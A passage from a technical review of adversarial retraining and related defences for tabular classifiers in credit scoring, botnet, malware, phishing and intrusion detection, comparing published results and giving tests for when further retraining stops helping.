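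The credit forest's result is harder to interpret. The forest separated the classes as poorly as the network did, yet the attack's success rate against it fell by nine tenths. Retraining may have removed most of the evasions, or it may only have made the search stall, because more of the small changes to a loan now leave the forest's score unchanged and give MoEvA2 no guidance. The attack on the forest ran for 100 generations. Running it for 1,000 against the retrained forest would help to distinguish the two explanations, as would testing that forest on the examples that evade the credit network.

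### Adding constraints as a defence

Simonetto and colleagues propose another defence, which gives the attacker more constraints to satisfy. The defender computes new features from pairs of existing ones and trains the classifier on the enlarged list. For features f₁ and f₂, whose averages in the training data are m₁ and m₂, the new feature is

fₑ = (x₁ ≥ m₁) XOR (x₂ ≥ m₂)

XOR, short for "exclusive or", equals 1 if exactly one of the two statements is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose the average loan is $15,000 and the average income is $75,000. An applicant with an income of $60,000 asks for $20,000, so only the loan is above average and fₑ is 1. If an attack lowers the loan to $14,000, neither number is above average, and fₑ must change to 0. An altered record that still has fₑ = 1 is infeasible.

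The XOR has no useful gradient, which is meant to hinder gradient attacks. To limit the number of new features, the defender pairs only the most important mutable features and keeps the number of pairs below a quarter of the original number of features. If this means choosing the features first and then pairing each with every other, there are 5 features and 10 pairs for the loans, and 19 features and 171 pairs for the botnet traffic.

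MoEvA2's success rates against each defence, and against the two together, were:

| Classifier | No defence | Retraining | Added constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, network | 97.48% | 82.00% | 80.43% | 77.23% |
| Botnet traffic, network | 100% | 0.8% | 0% | not tested |
| Loans, forest | 41.51% | 3.90% | 19.73% | 0.77% |
| Botnet traffic, forest | 5.41% | 4.67% | 6.63% | 4.67% |
| Malware, forest | 39.30% | 37.69% | 28.52% | 28.98% |
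| Phishing addresses, forest | 31.89% | 22.14% | 20.99% | 15.94% |

(The credit network's retraining figure is the one from the larger set, because the combined defence used the same number of examples. One of the paper's tables gives the combined result as 77.43% instead of 77.23%.)

In these results, the added constraints worked about as well as retraining for the phishing forest, better for the malware forest, and much worse for the credit forest. Combining the two defences helped in credit scoring and phishing detection, but in malware detection it did no better than the added constraints alone.

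However, the added constraints probably wouldn't stop a real attacker, because the lender's own software computes fₑ from the application. If an applicant asks for a smaller loan, the software sets fₑ correctly, whether or not the applicant knows it exists. Every real application therefore satisfies the new constraints, so they can only obstruct an attack that edits the list of features directly.

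The added XOR features obstruct such an attack in two ways. First, MoEvA2 has to change the loan amount and several XOR features together, and it is unlikely to find the right combination by chance. Second, the changes to the XOR features may use up the perturbation budget. Flipping a yes-or-no feature is a change of size 1, while the whole budget for the loan attack was 0.2. If the distance counts the added features like any others, the attacker can't move even one of the five loan features from one side of its average to the other.

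The same arithmetic could explain the perfect result on the botnet network. Each of the 19 chosen features appears in 18 pairs, so moving one of them across its average flips 18 XOR features, which is a straight-line distance of √18, or about 4.24. Any evasion that needed one such crossing would therefore exceed the attack budget of 4, even if the attacker had changed the traffic very little.

A fairer test would leave the added features out of the distance and recompute them after every change, as CAPGD's repair step already does for equations. The defence might still help, because a classifier that uses the XOR features may be harder to fool. But the published results don't distinguish that benefit from the effect of obstacles that exist only in feature space. The same doubt applies to the fall in C-PGD's success rate on the loans from 9.85% to zero, because C-PGD failed to satisfy new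 constraints that an applicant would satisfy automatically.

### Adversarial training on five newer networks

In the 2024 study that introduced CAA, Simonetto and colleagues tested five neural network designs for tabular data with and without adversarial training on PGD examples. The results show what a defence more thorough than a single round of retraining can achieve on the same kinds of data.

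Besides TabTransformer and TabNet, the designs were RLN, which penalises large weights individually, STG, which learns to switch off features it doesn't need, and VIME, which learns partly by filling in missing features. *TabularBench* later published the accuracy and recall of the same networks on unaltered inputs (recall is the share of the malicious class that a classifier catches). From these we can calculate the false alarms. In each cell, the figure before the arrow is for standard training and the one after it for adversarial training:

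| Network | Loans: robust accuracy | Loans: good borrowers rejected | Phishing: robust accuracy | Phishing: legitimate addresses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 7.9% → 70.3% | 38% → 45% | 8.9% → 56.7% | 6% → 8% |
| RLN | 0.0% → 63.0% | 37% → 39% | 10.8% → 56.2% | 6% → 9% |
| VIME | 2.4% → 10.4% | 36% → 35% | 49.5% → 69.8% | 7% → 8% |
| STG | 53.6% → 12.1% | 36% → 6% | 58.0% → 90.0% | 9% → 22% |
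| TabNet | 0.4% → 0.0% | 35% → 0% | 11.0% → 91.8% | 5% → 59% |

RLN's result on the loans is the most encouraging in the table. Before adversarial training, CAA made RLN accept every loan it had correctly rejected. After adversarial training, RLN detected 63% of the bad loans under attack and rejected only slightly more good borrowers than before.

TabNet's 91.8% on phishing is even higher but mostly misleading, because the network flags 59% of legitimate addresses as phishing, and a classifier that flags nearly everything is hard to evade. STG's 90.0% has the same problem to a lesser degree. On the loans, both networks had the opposite problem. TabNet accepted every applicant, and STG caught only about one bad loan in six even without an attack.

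Robust accuracy here is a share of all the malicious inputs, whereas the 2021 success rate is a share of the bad loans caught before the attack. By the 2021 measure, CAA's success rate is 5% against the adversarially trained TabTransformer, 9% against RLN and 84% against VIME. The rate for VIME is close to the 85.20% for the retrained network in 2021, but the other two rates show that not every network does so badly on the credit data.

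The comparison doesn't show what made the difference, because several things changed at once. The networks had different designs, the defence made new examples throughout training, and the defence and attack budgets were closer together. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025), which reuses the *TabularBench* networks, gives a defence budget of 0.3 and an attack budget of 0.5. VIME's result shows that adversarial training with closer budgets doesn't guarantee robustness either.

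### Botnet and malware results that depend on the search

On botnet traffic, adversarial training raised VIME's robust accuracy from 40.8% to 94.0% and RLN's from 94.0% to 97.1%, while TabTransformer and STG stayed at about 95%. TabNet's botnet detection rate fell from 96% to 0.2%, but its overall accuracy was still 99.3% because fewer than 1% of records come from botnets.

These figures come from a search of 100 generations, which is too short for this dataset. When Simonetto and colleagues ran the search for 1,000 generations against the networks with standard training, the robust accuracy of RLN and VIME fell to zero. RLN's original 94.0% was therefore due more to the short search than to the network's robustness, and its 97.1% after adversarial training may be no more reliable. The 2021 botnet result is stronger evidence in this respect, because MoEvA2 ran for 1,000 generations and still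 succeeded on only 0.8% of the inputs.

For malware, *TabularBench* reports robust accuracy between 93% and 97% for the networks with standard training, and between 92% and 99% after adversarial training. It describes all of these networks as completely robust. But the attack hardly worked on the undefended networks, so these results can't show whether adversarial training helped. All the published malware accuracies are whole percentages, which suggests a test on about 100 files. If so, RLN's improvement from 94% to 96% means that it classified about two more files correctly.

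Malware detectors may also still need defending. In 2021, MoEvA2 evaded a forest on the same kind of features 39.30% of the time with a smaller budget. The networks may be more robust than the forest, or CAA may have searched too briefly among 24,222 features. AIMED, which edits working programs, is a more relevant test than MoEvA2 or CAA.

### Adding synthetic data

*TabularBench* also tested whether more training data makes adversarial training work better. It used six methods to produce synthetic records, up to 100 times as many as in the original data. Five of the methods train a program to imitate the data. The sixth, Cutmix, combines half the features of one record with half the features of another from the same class. During training, each batch of real records came with an equally large batch of synthetic ones, and the attack altered half of each batch.

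In 16 of 20 combinations of network and dataset, at least one kind of synthetic data gave higher robust accuracy than adversarial training alone. Cutmix was best in seven of the 20, more often than any method that needs a trained generator. The advantage also lasted under stronger attacks. On phishing addresses, with ten times the usual attack budget, the best TabNet trained with synthetic data stayed above 40% robust accuracy, while the TabNet trained without it fell to zero.

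The count of 16 somewhat overstates the benefit of synthetic data, because it comes from comparing the best of six methods with a single baseline. Even if every method had only random effects, the best of the six would usually beat the baseline. A defender can avoid this bias by choosing the method on validation data and measuring it once on a separate test set.

However, two of the four exceptions, STG and TabNet on phishing addresses, should not count against synthetic data. Without it, these networks had high robust accuracy because they flagged so many legitimate addresses. Synthetic data from a generator called CTGAN reduced the share of legitimate addresses flagged by the adversarially trained TabNet from 59% to about 20%.

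Across the credit networks, *TabularBench* found that ordinary and robust accuracy were almost unrelated after standard training (a correlation of 0.15) but closely related after adversarial training (0.76). Part of the correlation is built into the measure, since a network can't catch more bad loans under attack than it does without one, and a network that has stopped rejecting loans will score badly on both. But after standard training, the correlation is too weak for a defender to choose a robust network by its ordinary accuracy.

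### Models that learn from a table in their input

Tabular foundation models are a newer alternative, trained in advance on large numbers of synthetic tables. A bank would give the model a new application along with up to about 10,000 past loans and their outcomes (the context). The model then predicts the new loan's outcome without further training.

Djilani and colleagues attacked two of these models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with CAA. On the loan data, robust accuracy was 8.5% for TabPFNv2 and 10.2% for TabICL, compared with 52.6% for STG with standard training. The newer models were no more robust to the attack than most of the older ones.

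Some models classify loans using examples supplied as context, without training on the bank's data. Djilani and colleagues defended such a model with a method similar to retraining, replacing the example loans step by step with adversarially altered ones while leaving the model's parameters unchanged. Robust accuracy on the loans rose from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%. Adversarial fine-tuning of the parameters, the more conventional approach, helped less. A bank can change the context quickly and reverse the change easily, but more than half of the bad loans still got through.

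They cite an adversarially trained STG with a robust accuracy of 81.5% on the loans as a benchmark for what is possible. That figure is surprisingly high, since the adversarially trained STG in the table above has only 12.1%. If they used a network from *TabularBench* unchanged, it must be the version with CTGAN data, because no other adversarially trained STG there catches 81.5% of the bad loans even without an attack. That version rejects about 58% of good borrowers. It would then be another model that is robust because it rejects so many applicants, and the gap between the foundation models and the best older network would be less discouraging than it looks.

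### A large test on network intrusions

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) is the most recent of these studies and covers the widest range of model types and attack methods. It tested eight attack methods on 15 models that classify network traffic as normal or malicious. The data consisted of 6.3 million traffic records covering 20 types of intrusion. After adversarial training, the attacks' average success rate fell from 0.56 to 0.25.

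Alatawi calls the fall in the attack success rate from 0.56 to 0.25 a reduction of 44.46%, which appears to be a slip. Dividing 0.25 by 0.56 gives about 44.6%, but that is the share of the original rate that remained, so the reduction is about 55%. The abstract gives the starting rate as 0.41, but the paper's other figures support 0.56. The models caught an average of 87% of intrusions when the test set contained only ordinary ones, and 67% when it also contained adversarial ones. Given the published numbers of ordinary and adversarial intrusions, this implies a success rate of about 0.56.

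A more serious problem is that Alatawi generated all the examples against a single undefended neural network, then tried them on the other models before and after retraining. The examples used for retraining came from the same network and the same eight methods. The drop from 0.56 to 0.25 therefore shows that the models learned to recognise more examples of a familiar kind, but not how often an attacker who searched against a retrained model would succeed.

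Alatawi trained another classifier to tell which of the eight methods had produced an example, and it was right 97% of the time, which is direct evidence that the examples were easy to recognise. For PGD and three other methods, it was almost never wrong. The retrained models also had a separate label for adversarial traffic, alongside normal and malicious, so they could learn the marks that each method leaves, and examples from a ninth method might have none of those marks.

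Some of those scores may arise because the attacks changed the scaled features without any protocol constraints, so an altered record could contain, for example, a fraction of a packet. Alatawi acknowledges that the test concerns features and not traffic that anyone could send. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* sorts attackers into ten scenarios by what they know. In that scheme, this attacker has the training data but neither the target model nor the domain constraints. The 2021 tests gave the attacker all three.

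Success rates also varied widely around the average. After adversarial training, the rate was 0.05 for PGD and 0.03 for a one-step gradient attack, but 0.44 for ZOO, which estimates gradients from queries, and 0.39 for a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Combining several ordinary models instead reduced the Carlini-Wagner rate to 0.09, but left the PGD rate at 0.98.

Alatawi's best defence, an ensemble of adversarially trained tree models, reduced the average attack success rate to 0.03. Seven of the eight attacks failed completely, and ZOO succeeded 27% of the time. Alatawi chose this type of tree model because it had done best in the earlier comparison of retrained models, so the result may be slightly optimistic even for replayed examples. The code is public, so someone could now run the missing test by attacking the ensemble itself, with constraints that keep the traffic possible.

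## Recognising when more retraining no longer helps

After retraining, 85% of attacks on the credit network still succeeded. A defender with a result like this has to decide whether to retrain again. Another round, or a larger set of adversarial examples, may lower the success rate further. It may also achieve nothing, because the new examples resemble the old ones, the attack finds a new evasion after every round, the altered inputs have come to match benign ones, or the classifier has overfitted to the training attacks. The remedies differ, so it is worth finding the cause before using more computing time.

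### Checking that progress has stopped

Retraining has reached a plateau when the success rate of a fresh attack on held-out inputs no longer falls by more than the measurement error. Suppose 80 of 200 inputs (40%) evaded the classifier before the latest round and 72 (36%) evade it now. Both tests used the same inputs, so the defender can compare the results input by input. If 18 of the earlier evasions now fail and 10 inputs evade for the first time, the net gain is 8. This is smaller than the margin of error, which is about 1.96 × √(18 + 10), or 10, so the test does not show that the latest round helped.

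When the training examples no longer add new information, few inputs change in either direction. Many changes in both directions suggest that retraining closes some evasions and opens others. A genetic search also gives different results by chance, so the defender should run the attack twice on the same classifier to see how many inputs change without retraining.

A flat success rate can also hide real progress. Suppose the feature in the one-feature malware detector could take any value instead of only whole numbers. The highest benign value is 3, the lowest malicious value is 6, and the attacker can lower a value by up to 2.9 but stops as soon as the file evades. After each attack, the defender adds the altered file and moves the threshold to the new midpoint:

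| Retrainings | Threshold | Change needed to evade | Does the file evade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | yes |
| 1 | 3.75 | 2.25 | yes |
| 2 | 3.375 | 2.63 | yes |
| 3 | 3.19 | 2.81 | yes |
| 4 | 3.09 | 2.91 | no |

The attack succeeds on this file through three retrainings and fails after the fourth. A defender who looked only at the success rate would have given up too early, even though the smallest change needed to evade rose with each retraining. An attack that used its whole budget would have gone straight to 3.1, and a single retraining would have moved the threshold to 3.05. The defender should therefore check the distances as well as the success rate before declaring a plateau, and make sure that the training attack doesn't stop at the boundary.

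### More examples of the same kind

In the original one-feature detector, retraining with a budget of 2 moves the threshold to 3.5. Adding another thousand malicious files with 4 calls each would not move it further, because the classifier already labels such files correctly.

Simonetto and colleagues came close to the point where more retraining no longer helps with their credit network. When they roughly tripled the number of adversarial examples, to 94,000, MoEvA2's success rate fell from 85.20% to 82.00%, or 128 fewer loans out of 4,000. The drop is about twice the sampling error, but the two rates come from different trained networks, and another random seed could also have shifted the rate.

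The larger set could also include loans that C-PGD had not altered successfully, which the smaller set left out. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the greater variety of loans. If so, tripling the number of similar examples would have achieved even less.

If every further tripling removed another 3.2 points, lowering the success rate to 50% would take ten more triplings and more than five billion adversarial examples. Two results are far too few to establish such a trend, but they show how little the extra examples helped. The procedure could supply at most about 183,000 examples, because it takes no more than one from each bad loan in the training data.

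Even the 82% may be too low. After retraining on the larger set, the search found a mislabelled version of 89.00% of the loans, but for 7% of the loans it never found one that was also feasible and within budget, compared with only 2.4% before retraining. A longer search might find one for some of that 7%.

A learning curve can show whether more adversarial examples would help. The defender draws a random quarter and a random half of the existing examples, trains one copy of the classifier on each subset and another on the whole set, then attacks all three afresh. Drawing the subsets at random keeps the mix of examples the same, so only their number varies. Collecting more would be reasonable if the attack success rates were 60%, 52% and 45%, but not if they were 47%, 45% and 45%.

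The defender can then test whether variety helps by replacing half of the full set with examples from another attack, keeping the total the same. An improvement would show that the classifier needed different examples rather than more of the same kind. This is consistent with the results for text and malware classifiers, where quadrupling the number of unrealistic examples did not help but a smaller number of realistic ones did.

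### New attacks in every round

A classifier may learn every example it receives and still be fooled by the next attack. Hayes and Danezis (2017) tested this in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*. They trained a neural network to generate universal perturbations for small photographs. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that causes a classifier to mislabel most of the images to which an attacker adds it. They then retrained the classifier on the altered images and trained a new generator against it, repeating the process for 20 rounds.

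After every retraining, the classifier recognised nearly all the images from the attack it had just trained on, but new patterns still fooled it. The attack's success rate fell by 25% between the first round and the last, and then neither side improved. It is unclear whether the 25% is a share of the original rate or a number of percentage points. Before any retraining, the attack made this type of classifier mislabel about 67% of images, so the final rate would be roughly 50% if the 25% is a share, or 42% if it is percentage points.

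Hayes and Danezis sensibly propose that if retraining is a real defence, the error on new adversarial examples should tend towards zero over many rounds. In their experiments it did not, although the defence would have looked almost perfect if tested only by replaying the old patterns.

An attacker with no distance limit is even harder to stop by retraining. In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) used a generator that draws handwritten digits from scratch instead of altering existing ones. In each round, they adjusted the generator to fool the current classifier, added 80,000 of its images to the training data, and trained the classifier until it labelled almost all of that data correctly. In the first few rounds, each adjustment raised the share of generated images that fooled the classifier above 80%. The same happened after 30 rounds,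 when the training data included about 2.4 million generated images.

Dunn and colleagues used the same kind of defence against an earlier attack whose generator stays fixed, and the classifier quickly learned to resist it. A low success rate for a fixed attack is therefore weak evidence that the classifier will resist an attack that adapts.

Wrong labels may explain some of the 80%. The generator is given a digit to draw, and that digit is used as the correct label even when the drawing goes wrong. People judged that about four in five images made to attack a different classifier matched their intended labels. If the proportion was similar here, each round added about 16,000 images with doubtful labels, and some of the apparent evasions were images that the classifier had classified correctly. Labelling errors still seem unlikely to account for most of the apparent evasions.

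Network traffic gives a more constrained case. Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026), in *NetGuise*, tested classifiers that identify the application behind encrypted traffic, using an attack that disguises one application's traffic as another's. Both sides retrained in every round. The share of altered connections that the classifier mistook for the chosen application was:

| Rounds of retraining | Success rate | Reduction from the previous round |
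|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4% | – |
| 1 | 62.8% | 19.6 points |
| 2 | 52.4% | 10.4 points |
| 3 | 46.8% | 5.6 points |
| 4 | 43.5% | 3.3 points |

Each reduction is a little over half the one before. If that pattern continued, the success rate would level off at around 39%, so further rounds would lower it by only about four points in total. Three weaker attacks in the same experiment ended with success rates of 17.8%, 15.8% and 4.5%. The level at which the rate settles depends on the attack as well as the classifier, and a defender who had tested only the weakest attack would have thought retraining had solved the problem.

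The classifier in this experiment trained on the original data and only the latest round's examples. Some of the remaining evasions may therefore be old ones that it had stopped detecting. RAD, which keeps every example, might have left fewer evasions.

Wu and colleagues warn that the later rounds also carry a growing risk of false positives. To catch the remaining disguised traffic, the classifier has to draw its boundary more tightly around legitimate traffic, and may start to exclude some legitimate connections. The success rates don't measure this increase in false positives, but even a small one would cancel the benefit. Suppose the classifier sees 10,000 legitimate connections for every 100 disguised ones. The fourth round catches about three more disguised connections. If it raised the false positive rate by only 0.03 percentage points, it would also misclassify three more legitimate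 ones.

A defender can turn this comparison into a stopping rule. Another round is worthwhile only if

Δs · N_attack · c_miss > Δf · N_benign · c_alarm

where Δs is the expected fall in the success rate and Δf the expected rise in the false alarm rate. The two N's are the numbers of attacked and benign inputs in normal use, and the two c's are the costs of a missed attack and a false alarm. The changes measured in the previous round give a first estimate, usually an optimistic one for Δs, since the gains tend to shrink.

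The defender needs to keep the adversarial examples from every round to tell why an attack still succeeds after retraining. If the classifier detects all of these examples but a fresh run of the same attack succeeds, the attack is producing new evasions. If examples from earlier rounds evade the classifier again, later retraining has undone the earlier gains, and training on the full collection may be enough to restore them.

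An attacker limited to a few kinds of edit may eventually run out of new evasions, because they have fewer possible inputs than a generator that can draw any digit. But a finite number of feasible inputs can still be far too large to cover. With 100 yes-or-no features and up to five changes, each input has about 79 million altered versions. If new evasions keep appearing, a defender can generate attacks throughout training instead of once per round, or prevent the attacker from changing some features.

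### Altered inputs that match benign ones

In the one-feature detector, an attacker who can remove four calls turns the malicious files with 6 and 7 calls into files with 2 and 3, the same counts as two of the benign files. Thresholds of 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5 each misclassify two of the six files. No other rule based on the number of calls can do better, because any such rule must give files with the same count the same label.

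The general formula for the lowest possible error is

minimum error = Σₓ min(P(x, benign), P(x, malicious))

P(x, benign) is the probability that an input is benign and has the feature values x, and P(x, malicious) is the probability that it is malicious and has the values x after the attack. Where the two classes share the same values, the best a classifier can do is choose the more common class and misclassify the other. With the six files equally likely, the minimum error rate, called the Bayes error, is 1/6 at 2 calls plus 1/6 at 3 calls, or one third. Retraining can't reduce it because it depends on the features and the attacker, not on the classifier.

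*Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) studies a detector for malicious Flash files, a format once common for web animations and games. The detector counts structural elements of 14 kinds, such as frames, sounds and buttons, and uses of 4,724 system classes and functions. The attacker may add elements and function calls, up to a limit k, but may not remove any, because that could break the malware. Maiorca and colleagues were surprised to find that retraining the detector on the evading examples could be ineffective.

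They distinguish two ways an altered file can evade detection. In blind-spot evasion, the file falls in a region of feature space with little or no training data, where the classifier's label is close to arbitrary. Retraining should work there, since it supplies the missing examples. In mimicry evasion, the file takes on the feature values of benign files. The weakness is then in the features, so no learning algorithm can remove it.

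The same attacker can use blind-spot evasion or mimicry, depending on the budget. For the six-call file in the one-feature detector, a budget of 2 allows only blind-spot evasion, while a budget of 3 allows mimicry. A defender who keeps raising the defence budget will therefore often reach evasions that retraining can't fix.

For an attacker who can only add things, the defender can look for exact matches without running an attack. Let x be a malicious input and b a benign one. The attacker can turn x into an exact copy of b's features if

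bᵢ ≥ xᵢ for every feature i, and Σᵢ (bᵢ − xᵢ) ≤ k

Suppose a malicious file has 1 frame, no sounds and 3 calls to a function that reads memory, while a benign file has 40 frames, 2 sounds and 3 such calls. The attacker needs 39 + 2 = 41 additions to make the malicious file match the benign one. If the benign file made only 2 such calls, no number of additions would be enough. Rules that link features could also prevent a match that this check allows. Checking 1,000 malicious files against 10,000 benign ones takes ten million simple comparisons, which a computer can finish quickly.

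Exact matches are rare when there are thousands of features, but near matches can be just as troublesome. Maiorca and colleagues therefore define a measure of how much the attack samples converge towards benign data. A simpler check is to compare the distance from each evading example to the nearest benign input with the usual distance between neighbouring benign inputs. Similar distances suggest mimicry.

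Another check is to train a new, flexible classifier to tell evading examples from benign inputs, then test it on unseen examples of both. If it does no better than chance, the features probably don't contain the information that retraining would need. Success is harder to interpret, because the new classifier may have learned to recognise only the traces of one particular attack. The defender should run a new attack against it before relying on it.

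When overlap is the cause, the defender has to change the information the classifier receives, for example by adding a feature that distinguishes the overlapping inputs. If the one-feature detector also recorded whether a program encrypts the user's files, a malicious program cut down to 2 calls might still be detectable. The new feature has to come from a new measurement. The XOR features in the added-constraints defence could not resolve an overlap, because two inputs with identical features would also have the same XOR values.

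The other way is to rely only on features that the attacker can't easily change. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, published in 2025, compares this approach with adversarial training.

In that comparison, about 95% of attacks on the adversarially trained malware detectors failed, with no loss of ordinary detection. Selecting only "non-fragile" features gave the most robust detectors, but somewhat worse ones at telling malware from harmless software. Combining adversarial training with ERDALT, the paper's own design method, stopped every attack in the test but also reduced detection somewhat. Retraining and better features can therefore work together. Because dropping features removes information the classifier could use against unaltered malware, it makes most sense where the overlap is large.

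### When separable data are not enough

Two classes are linearly separable if a straight line, or a flat surface when there are more than two features, can put all the benign inputs on one side and all the malicious ones on the other. RAD must eventually stop if the features have finitely many values, and its final training loss limits the damage on the training inputs. Despite the apparent conflict, these results and the claim that retraining is unlikely to work even on linearly separable data can both be true, because separating the original inputs is easier than separating the altered ones.

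Suppose a detector counts file operations and network operations. A benign program makes 2 of each and a malicious one makes 4 of each. The attacker can remove all the operations of either kind, but not of both. Retraining a linear classifier then goes as follows:

1. The classifier flags programs with more than 6 operations in total. The attacker removes the file operations, which leaves 0 and 4, and evades.
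2. After retraining, the classifier flags programs with more than 3 network operations. The attacker removes those instead, which leaves 4 and 0, and evades again.
3. The defender adds this example too, and now no straight line works. The benign program, at 2 and 2, lies exactly halfway between the two altered ones. A linear score at the halfway point is the average of the scores at the ends, so a classifier that flags both altered programs must also flag the benign one.

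Further rounds of retraining produce nothing new, and RAD stops with a classifier that still gets part of its own training data wrong, even though the original inputs were linearly separable. The classes don't overlap, because none of the altered programs matches the benign one. A decision tree that flags any program with more than 3 operations of either kind catches every version, so the defender needs to change the type of classifier rather than add examples.

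Retraining works much better when the altered inputs remain linearly separable from the benign ones. Assume that the learning algorithm always finds a separating line when one exists, and that the attack always finds an evasion when one exists. The classifier then labels all its training data correctly in every round, so any evasion the attack finds must be new. If there are finitely many possible altered inputs, the attack eventually runs out of new ones and RAD stops. At that point, no training input can evade the classifier within the defence budget.

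The claim depends on assumptions that real systems often fail to meet, so it is too strong as a general rule. Search algorithms miss evasions, and learning algorithms that limit the size of the weights may accept some training errors. RAD's result is also limited, since the algorithm can stop with training errors left, as it did in the two-feature example.

A defender can tell these cases apart by comparing how many errors a linear classifier and a more flexible one make on the final training set. If only the linear classifier makes many errors, it was the obstacle. If both do, overlap between the classes is more likely.

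### Overfitting to the training attacks

A classifier overfits when it learns details of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. During adversarial retraining, it may overfit to the particular inputs that the defender attacked or to the particular attack the defender used.

One reason more retraining can stop helping is robust overfitting. As training continues, the classifier gets better at resisting attacks on its training inputs, but its resistance on held-out inputs stops improving and then gets worse. Researchers know this effect mainly from adversarial training on images. Retraining in rounds makes it more likely, because each round adds more versions of the same inputs. Ten rounds on 1,000 malicious files may produce 10,000 adversarial examples, but these still come from only 1,000 independent files, which a large network may memorise.

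The test is to run the same fresh attack on both groups after every round. Suppose the success rates are:

| Round | Training inputs | Held-out inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 57% |
| 2 | 34% | 43% |
| 3 | 21% | 38% |
| 4 | 12% | 40% |
| 5 | 7% | 45% |

The defender should go back to the classifier from round 3, although they would have chosen round 5 if they had looked only at the results for training inputs. The final test still needs inputs that were not used to make this choice. Collecting more original malicious inputs, or using a smaller network, may delay the point at which the rates for training and held-out inputs diverge.

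Most of the evidence from malware detection concerns the second kind, in which the classifier fits the attack. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) compared retraining on feature-space attacks with retraining on problem-space attacks, which edit the malware itself. Retraining on feature-space attacks did not make the basic classifier robust enough against problem-space attacks. When the study retrained on one problem-space attack and tested against others, the improvement in detection depended on the training attack. Even retraining on realistic examples may therefore protect mainly against the method that made them.

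Robustness to one attack can fail to transfer to another even when the classifier has not overfitted. The training attack may never have changed the features that the second attack uses, so the classifier could not learn to resist those changes. This probably happened when PGD and MoEvA2 had too small a budget to imitate AIMED. The Android experiments of 2026 come closer to isolating the effect of the classifier's familiarity with particular edits. In those experiments, the same attack succeeded far more often once it had extra gadgets.

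Testing both attacks on both groups of inputs separates the two kinds of overfitting. Suppose the success rates are:

| Attack | Training inputs | Held-out inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The training attack, run afresh | 6% | 8% |
| An attack not used in training | 58% | 61% |

The columns are nearly the same, so the classifier hasn't memorised the inputs. The rows differ greatly, so its robustness is specific to the training attack. If the first row were 6% and 45%, memorised inputs would be the problem. The defender should also run both attacks on the original classifier, because the other attack may have been stronger from the start. If the training attack's success rate fell from 70% to 8% and the other's only from 65% to 61%, retraining has mainly helped against the attack it used.

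Further rounds with the same attack will then lower a success rate that no longer matters. Adding the second attack to the training is a better use of the time, provided the defender keeps a third for testing. Otherwise the classifier could overfit to both attacks, and the test would not reveal it.

### Finding the cause

Several causes can be present at once. For example, a classifier may have overfitted to one attack at a small budget and also face an overlap at a larger budget. It makes sense to start with tests that reuse existing results, such as replaying old examples and counting training errors, before running those that need new attacks or classifiers.

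| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The success rate is flat, but evading takes larger changes each round | Slow progress | Record the smallest evading change for each input | Continue, and let the training attack use its full budget |
| The success rate barely falls as the training set grows, and few inputs change from evading to caught or back | More examples of the same kind | Train on a random quarter, half and all of the examples, and attack each copy afresh | Stop adding similar examples; try another attack or other permitted edits |
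| The classifier catches all the old examples, but the same attack succeeds when run afresh | New attacks in every round | Run more rounds and plot fresh success rates and false alarms | Generate attacks throughout training, or limit what the attacker can change; stop when false alarms cost more than the gain |
| Examples from earlier rounds evade again | Forgotten examples | Replay the examples from every round | Train on all of them together |
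| False alarms rise whenever evasions fall, and training errors remain | Altered inputs match benign ones | Measure distances to the nearest benign inputs, and train a flexible classifier to tell the two groups apart | Add a new measurement, or rely on features the attacker can't change |
| Training errors remain, but a more flexible classifier removes them | The classifier is too simple | Train both types on the same data and attack both afresh | Change the type of classifier |
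| The attack fails on training inputs but succeeds on held-out ones | Robust overfitting | Plot both success rates by round | Return to the best earlier round; collect more original inputs |
| The training attack fails, but a different attack still succeeds | Overfitting to the training attack, or an attack that never changed the right features | Run both attacks on the original and the retrained classifier, and compare the features they change | Train on more varied attacks, and keep one for testing only |
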